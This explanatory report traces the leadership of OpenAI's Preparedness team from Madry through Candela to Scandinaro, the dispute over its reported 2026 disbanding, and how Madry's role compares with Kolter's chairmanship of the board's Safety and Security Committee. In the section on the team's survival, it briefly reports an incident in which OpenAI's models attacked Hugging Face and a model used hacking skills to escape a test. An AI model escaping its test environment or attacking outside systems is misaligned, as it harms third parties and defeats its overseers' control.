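Candela left as quietly as Madry had. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" three weeks earlier and was building things again, 11 years after he last contributed code. A company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the framework, which OpenAI published that day, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment. Candela was therefore in charge for most of the period before the revision.

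OpenAI did not immediately replace him. The spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. Some employees struggled to follow who was responsible for what. "I could never really tell what we had promised," one former employee told Obsolete, adding that they also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

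In late December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) gave the exact pay as $555,000 a year plus equity in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would face difficult problems almost at once. He wanted someone who could help give advanced hacking tools to defenders but not attackers, work out how to release biological capabilities, and gain confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Rogelberg described Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela.

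The equity raises concern about independence because a head of Preparedness may have to recommend delaying a product whose release would make his or her own shares more valuable. A salary creates a similar but weaker conflict, because it does not rise and fall with the company's value.

Scandinaro got the job in February 2026. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, and Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". His appointment suggests that OpenAI by then wanted someone who had worked on AI safety at a leading developer. Few people had done that when it appointed Madry in 2023, and a professor with a strong record in a neighbouring field was a more natural choice.

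### Did the team survive?

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving, and the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. Scandinaro was to study the possible effects of self-improving AI, according to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026).

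"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site that had repeated the story without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that this was largely the arrangement the Financial Times had described, and that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

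The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as a team. The three leaders' fields are the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework, so each category still had someone in charge. Constantin worried that no single team could now see all the risks together. That could matter when risks interact, for example if a model uses its hacking skills to escape from a test, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Jain could coordinate the three groups, but as head of safety she also had other responsibilities. About a week after the reorganisation, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so the hardest decision under the new arrangement came almost immediately.

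By then Madry had left too. On 21 May 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a brief summary of a report in The Verge. He had been at the company for three years but had led Preparedness for less than nine months before he was reassigned in 2024, and he then spent nearly two years in research. (AIChief dates the reassignment to the summer of 2025, a year too late.)

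The subject of his venture overlapped with concerns he had raised earlier. At MIT in 2024, he had said that OpenAI used the word "preparedness" as well as "safety" because society had to prepare for the benefits of AI and for large changes in how people live and work. He said governments should be thinking about the labour market, among other things.

### A professor on the board

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who taught a tutorial on adversarial robustness with Madry in 2018, is a useful comparison. Madry went to work for OpenAI, whereas Kolter joined its board and kept his university job. In September 2024, two months after Madry's reassignment, OpenAI named Kolter chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases.

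When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its members included Madry, Altman, the head of security and the chief scientist, so the people who ran the company's safety work were also helping to oversee it. Altman was no longer a member when Kolter became chair.

| | Madry as head of Preparedness | Kolter as committee chair |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a university | On leave from MIT | Still working at Carnegie Mellon |
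| Technical access | Worked beside the people building the models | Relies mainly on what OpenAI's staff report |
| Power over a release | Could supply evidence and advice | Leads a committee that can halt it |
| Who could move him | OpenAI's management | The board, not management |
| Length of service | Less than nine months | Since September 2024, and still chair in 2026 |

Madry had much better technical access. He said on the MIT panel that the privilege of working at OpenAI was being able to "see into the future" by half a year, or at most a year. He told his team they would have to work side by side with the people developing the technology to understand the new risks. A committee chair with another job cannot do this every day. If OpenAI's own employees had trouble finding out what the company had promised and whether it had done it, a director who depends on their reports may have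 even more trouble.

Kolter has the stronger formal position. Altman cannot assign him to a different project, and Kolter does not need OpenAI's management to approve of his conclusions. But he is not fully independent. His committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns a significant share of it. If the committee delays an important model, the foundation may have less money for its charitable work.

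Their university posts explain less of the difference between Madry and Kolter than one might expect, because both men kept them. Madry could return to his professorship, which makes it easier to resign on principle. He showed in 2023 that he was willing to resign, although he did so in support of the chief executive. Unlike Kolter, he worked for the management whose models he was grading. Comparing two people cannot show how professors in general fare in such jobs, and Kolter may have served longer partly because directors usually change less often than managers.

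OpenAI strengthened the committee in 2026 by adding Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC and Madry's co-author from 2011. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, noted that he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he knew the company from the inside but no longer worked there. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on evaluating frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to withdraw from the center's work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models, so the government lost his help with evaluations.
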